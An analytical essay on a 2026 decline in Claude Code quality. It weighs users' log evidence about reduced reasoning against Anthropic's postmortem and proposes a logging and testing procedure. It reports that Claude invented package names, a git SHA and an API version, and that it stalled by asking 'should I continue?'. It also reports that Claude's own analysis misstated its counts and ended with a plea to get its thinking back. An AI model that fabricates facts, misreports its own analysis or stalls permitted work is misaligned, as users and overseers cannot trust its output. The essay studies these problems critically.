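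Reads per edit and edits to unread files are useful signs because users can count them even if the provider hides the reasoning. But they reflect reasoning only indirectly. An agent may read less because it thinks less, because it has already seen the code, or because it has moved from exploring a codebase to finishing a large edit.

### Testing the inference

The correlation of 0.971 is good evidence that signature length tracks the length of the visible text. It is weaker evidence about the full reasoning, because the text Anthropic returns is a summary. The figure of 2,200 characters therefore estimates summary length, and the relative fall is more informative than the character counts.

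A change of model could also explain part of the fall. Anthropic tells developers not to interpret signatures and notes that they became much longer with the Claude 4 models, so their length can change without any change in reasoning. The team's baseline ended on 8 February. Claude Code made adaptive thinking the default the next day as part of the move to Claude Opus 4.6, so much of the baseline probably came from an older model.

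The medians also leave out every step on which Claude didn't reason, so they can't show how often it reasoned. Adaptive thinking automatically allows reasoning between tool calls, which could produce more, shorter thinking blocks and lower the median even if total reasoning stayed the same. The logs contain about one thinking block for every 13 tool calls. Tracking that ratio week by week would have given a rough trigger rate.

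Nearly all of the decline came in February, when users could still read Claude Code's reasoning. The analysis links the decline to when Claude Code hid the reasoning, but hiding reasoning does not reduce it. The team estimates that the median block was 560 characters long just before the text began to disappear and 600 afterwards.

Reads per edit fell early too:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit |
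|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

The largest drop, from 21.8 to 6.3, came during the period the team regarded as good, before adaptive thinking became the default. It probably reflects a change in the work, or chance in a week with only a few days of logs. The baseline is also small, at about 1,160 edits (calculated from the 72 edits to unread files, which were 6.2 per cent of the total), compared with about 14,900 in the period from 8 March.

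The workload grew at the same time. The team ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, by early March. Subagents, which other agents start, made 26 per cent of March's requests. One agent may have read a file that another then edited, and a simple count could include that as an edit to an unread file. Session length also matters, because Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows.

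The analysis attributes some of the growth to Claude's mistakes and retries, but the 80-fold rise in requests it reports doesn't show how much work those mistakes caused. It counts 1,498 requests in February and 119,341 in March, while the number of user prompts hardly changed (5,608 and 5,701). A prompt normally takes at least one request, so the February data are almost certainly incomplete.

Claude wrote the analysis, and some of it needed a closer check. The team used a script that blocked Claude from stopping when its message contained phrases such as "should I continue?". The analysis reports that the script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the team built it in response to the decline, so the zero may only mean that the script did not exist yet. Running the same list of phrases over the older transcripts would have been a fair comparison. The total of 173 also doesn't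 match the breakdowns, which add up to 149 by category and 176 by day. The analysis also names 5 p.m. as the hour with the least thinking, at 423 characters, but its own table gives 373 for 7 p.m., from a larger sample.

The document ends with a plea from Claude to "give me back my ability to think". Claude also writes there that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply, so the plea provides no evidence beyond the logs.

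Even with these faults, the behavioural changes are large, and several are in the same direction. They are good evidence that this team's sessions got worse, but much weaker evidence that a cut in reasoning caused this.

### Two replies from Boris Cherny

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied his reply to Hacker News under the username bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning changed only the interface and did not affect thinking or its budget. He added that Claude might have mistaken missing text in the transcripts for missing thinking. That objection does not refute the signature estimates, which the team used because the text was missing.

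Cherny named two changes that could have reduced thinking: adaptive thinking on 9 February and a default effort level of medium on 3 March. Only the first came early enough to explain a fall by late February. Cherny still treated the complaint as mainly about the default effort level, and suggested that users who wanted more thinking raise that level.

Another user in the thread had already set effort to high and still saw poor results. At Cherny's request, this user sent five transcripts. After reading them, Cherny confirmed that every request had used high effort, and wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little reasoning. Claude had invented a list of software packages, part of a git SHA (the code that identifies a saved version of a program), and a version number for the programming interface of Stripe, a payments company. The turns with these fabrications had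 "zero reasoning emitted", while those with deep reasoning were correct.

This is the case's most direct evidence that missing reasoning mattered, because it links particular errors to particular turns. But the user chose the five transcripts because they had gone wrong, and Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning were correct. Reasoning could have helped Claude give the right git SHA only by leading it to look the SHA up.

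Cherny suggested a setting that turns off adaptive thinking and gives Claude a fixed reasoning budget. The user who had sent the transcripts tried it, got "similar poor results" and concluded that disabling adaptive thinking wasn't the solution. Another user reported that the same setting made a huge difference. Neither user ran the same tasks with and without the setting, so their results may have differed because they were doing different work or because of ordinary variation between runs.

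### What Anthropic found in April

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The API, which developers use directly, was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Moved the default from high to medium, mainly to cut long waits |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
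| Prompt limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final response |

Lowering the default was the only one of the three changes that directly set the model to think less. Anthropic added notices and a selector to make the setting clearer, but most users kept the default. The company later called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

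Claude Code was supposed to clear old thinking once when a user returned to an idle session, to make resuming cheaper. Because of the bug, it kept clearing old thinking on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using tools, Claude could lose reasoning from the task in progress. It then continued without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

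This resembles the removal test that Cheng and colleagues ran on recorded trajectories, but here the agent was doing real work. A trigger rate would not have revealed the problem, because Claude could reason on every turn and still lose what it had worked out earlier.

The third change limited visible text, not thinking. Even so, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

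Anthropic's findings support some parts of the users' account but not others:

| Claim | Support in the postmortem |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse for some users | Yes, from March |
| Claude thought less in March | Yes, for users on the default effort level |
| Thinking fell by two-thirds in February | None, since all three changes came later |
| The decline was tied to hiding the reasoning | None |
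| Anthropic rationed thinking according to server load | None |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the users' symptoms as closely matching the three causes, but the dates match less closely. The team's data ended on 1 April, so the length limit can't have affected it, and the bug can have affected only its last week.

Earlier in the month, Cherny had also raised the possibility that adaptive thinking gave some turns too little reasoning. The postmortem doesn't list this as a cause, but that doesn't rule it out. The user who sent him the transcripts remembered an invented git SHA from 20 March, before the bug and the length limit, and had not been using the default effort level, so none of the postmortem's three causes explains that error. Missing reasoning may have caused it, or Claude may have made the mistake anyway.

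*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users suspected Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but said it never intentionally degrades its models. The users' logs can't settle this, because they record what Claude did, not why Anthropic changed the product.

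### Why internal tests missed the problems

Anthropic's tests of medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company decided that this was a good tradeoff. But an average over many tasks is a poor measure of the effect on people who spend all day on the hardest ones, who may lose far more than the average user.

The bug went undetected because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

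Weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the prompt. Anthropic found the 3 per cent drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. If that means three percentage points, detecting it would take about 6,000 runs of each version when success rates are near one half, by the earlier estimate for paired runs.

The three changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. Cherny had said on Hacker News that the team catches regressions with "a mix of evals and vibes." Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test every system prompt change on each model, and to release more gradually any change that might lower quality.

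### A monitoring procedure

A team can start by logging a few things for each request, so that it can tell changes like these apart:

| What to log | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Product version, model and effort level | The lower default in March |
| Whether there was a thinking block | Turns that adaptive thinking left without reasoning |
| Thinking tokens | Shorter reasoning at medium effort |
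| Idle time and tokens read from the cache | The bug, which kept forcing the system to process old text again |
| Length of the visible text | The 25-word limit |

Signature length is no longer needed for this. The users asked Anthropic to report thinking tokens with each response, and its API now does so. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes how an organisation can export Claude Code's usage, costs and tool activity to its own monitoring system.

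The team should chart the trigger rate and the average length separately, and split both by whether a request follows new user input or only a tool result. Claude does most of its reasoning after user input, so without the split, a shift towards longer autonomous runs would look like a fall in thinking.

Next, the team should pair these counts with behavioural signs, such as reads per edit, edits to unread files and interruptions per 1,000 tool calls. It should define each sign before looking for a decline, apply the same definition to old and new logs, and report the results by project. For edits to unread files, the team must specify how far back a read can be and still count, and whether a read by another agent counts.

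Signs that depend on the user's mood deserve less weight. The AMD team found that the word "great" became 47 per cent less common in its prompts, but Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) suggests that such a change could also happen because people get used to a tool, expect more of it and notice its flaws.

When the logs suggest a decline, the team should compare settings on the same tasks, because a change of tasks can make a small drop look large. The operator of BridgeBench, a benchmark for fabricated answers, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent. VentureBeat reported that the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six they shared, he put the change at 87.6 to 85.4 per cent, and most of that came from a single fabrication.

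The team can take useful test tasks from its own work, restoring the code to the same starting point before each run. It can run each task several times at medium and high effort, then with adaptive thinking on and off where the product allows it, changing one setting at a time. At least one task should include a break of more than an hour, because a test without one would have missed the bug.

The team should also inspect failures on turns without reasoning, but it needs the successes for comparison. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns:

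| | Turns | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 700 | 15 | 2.1% |
| With reasoning | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |

Three-quarters of the failures happened on turns without reasoning, but 70 per cent of all turns had no reasoning, so this is little evidence that skipping it caused the failures. The similar rates don't show that the agent was right to skip reasoning either. If it skips reasoning on the easier turns, those turns should fail less often. The team can apply the restart test described earlier to each of the 15 failed turns to find out whether those turns needed reasoning. It should also check whether reasoning leads the agent to look up the fact it had invented.

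Changes to prompts need the same treatment, even when they do not mention thinking. As described earlier, Anthropic advises running a sample of real traffic with and without the new wording. An earlier version of its guidance also warned that asking Claude to think less often may reduce quality on tasks that benefit from reasoning. It recommended lowering the effort level first, because a prompt's effect depends on its exact wording. A team that adds several instructions at once should also test them one at a time, as Anthropic did when it found the line that had caused the problem.
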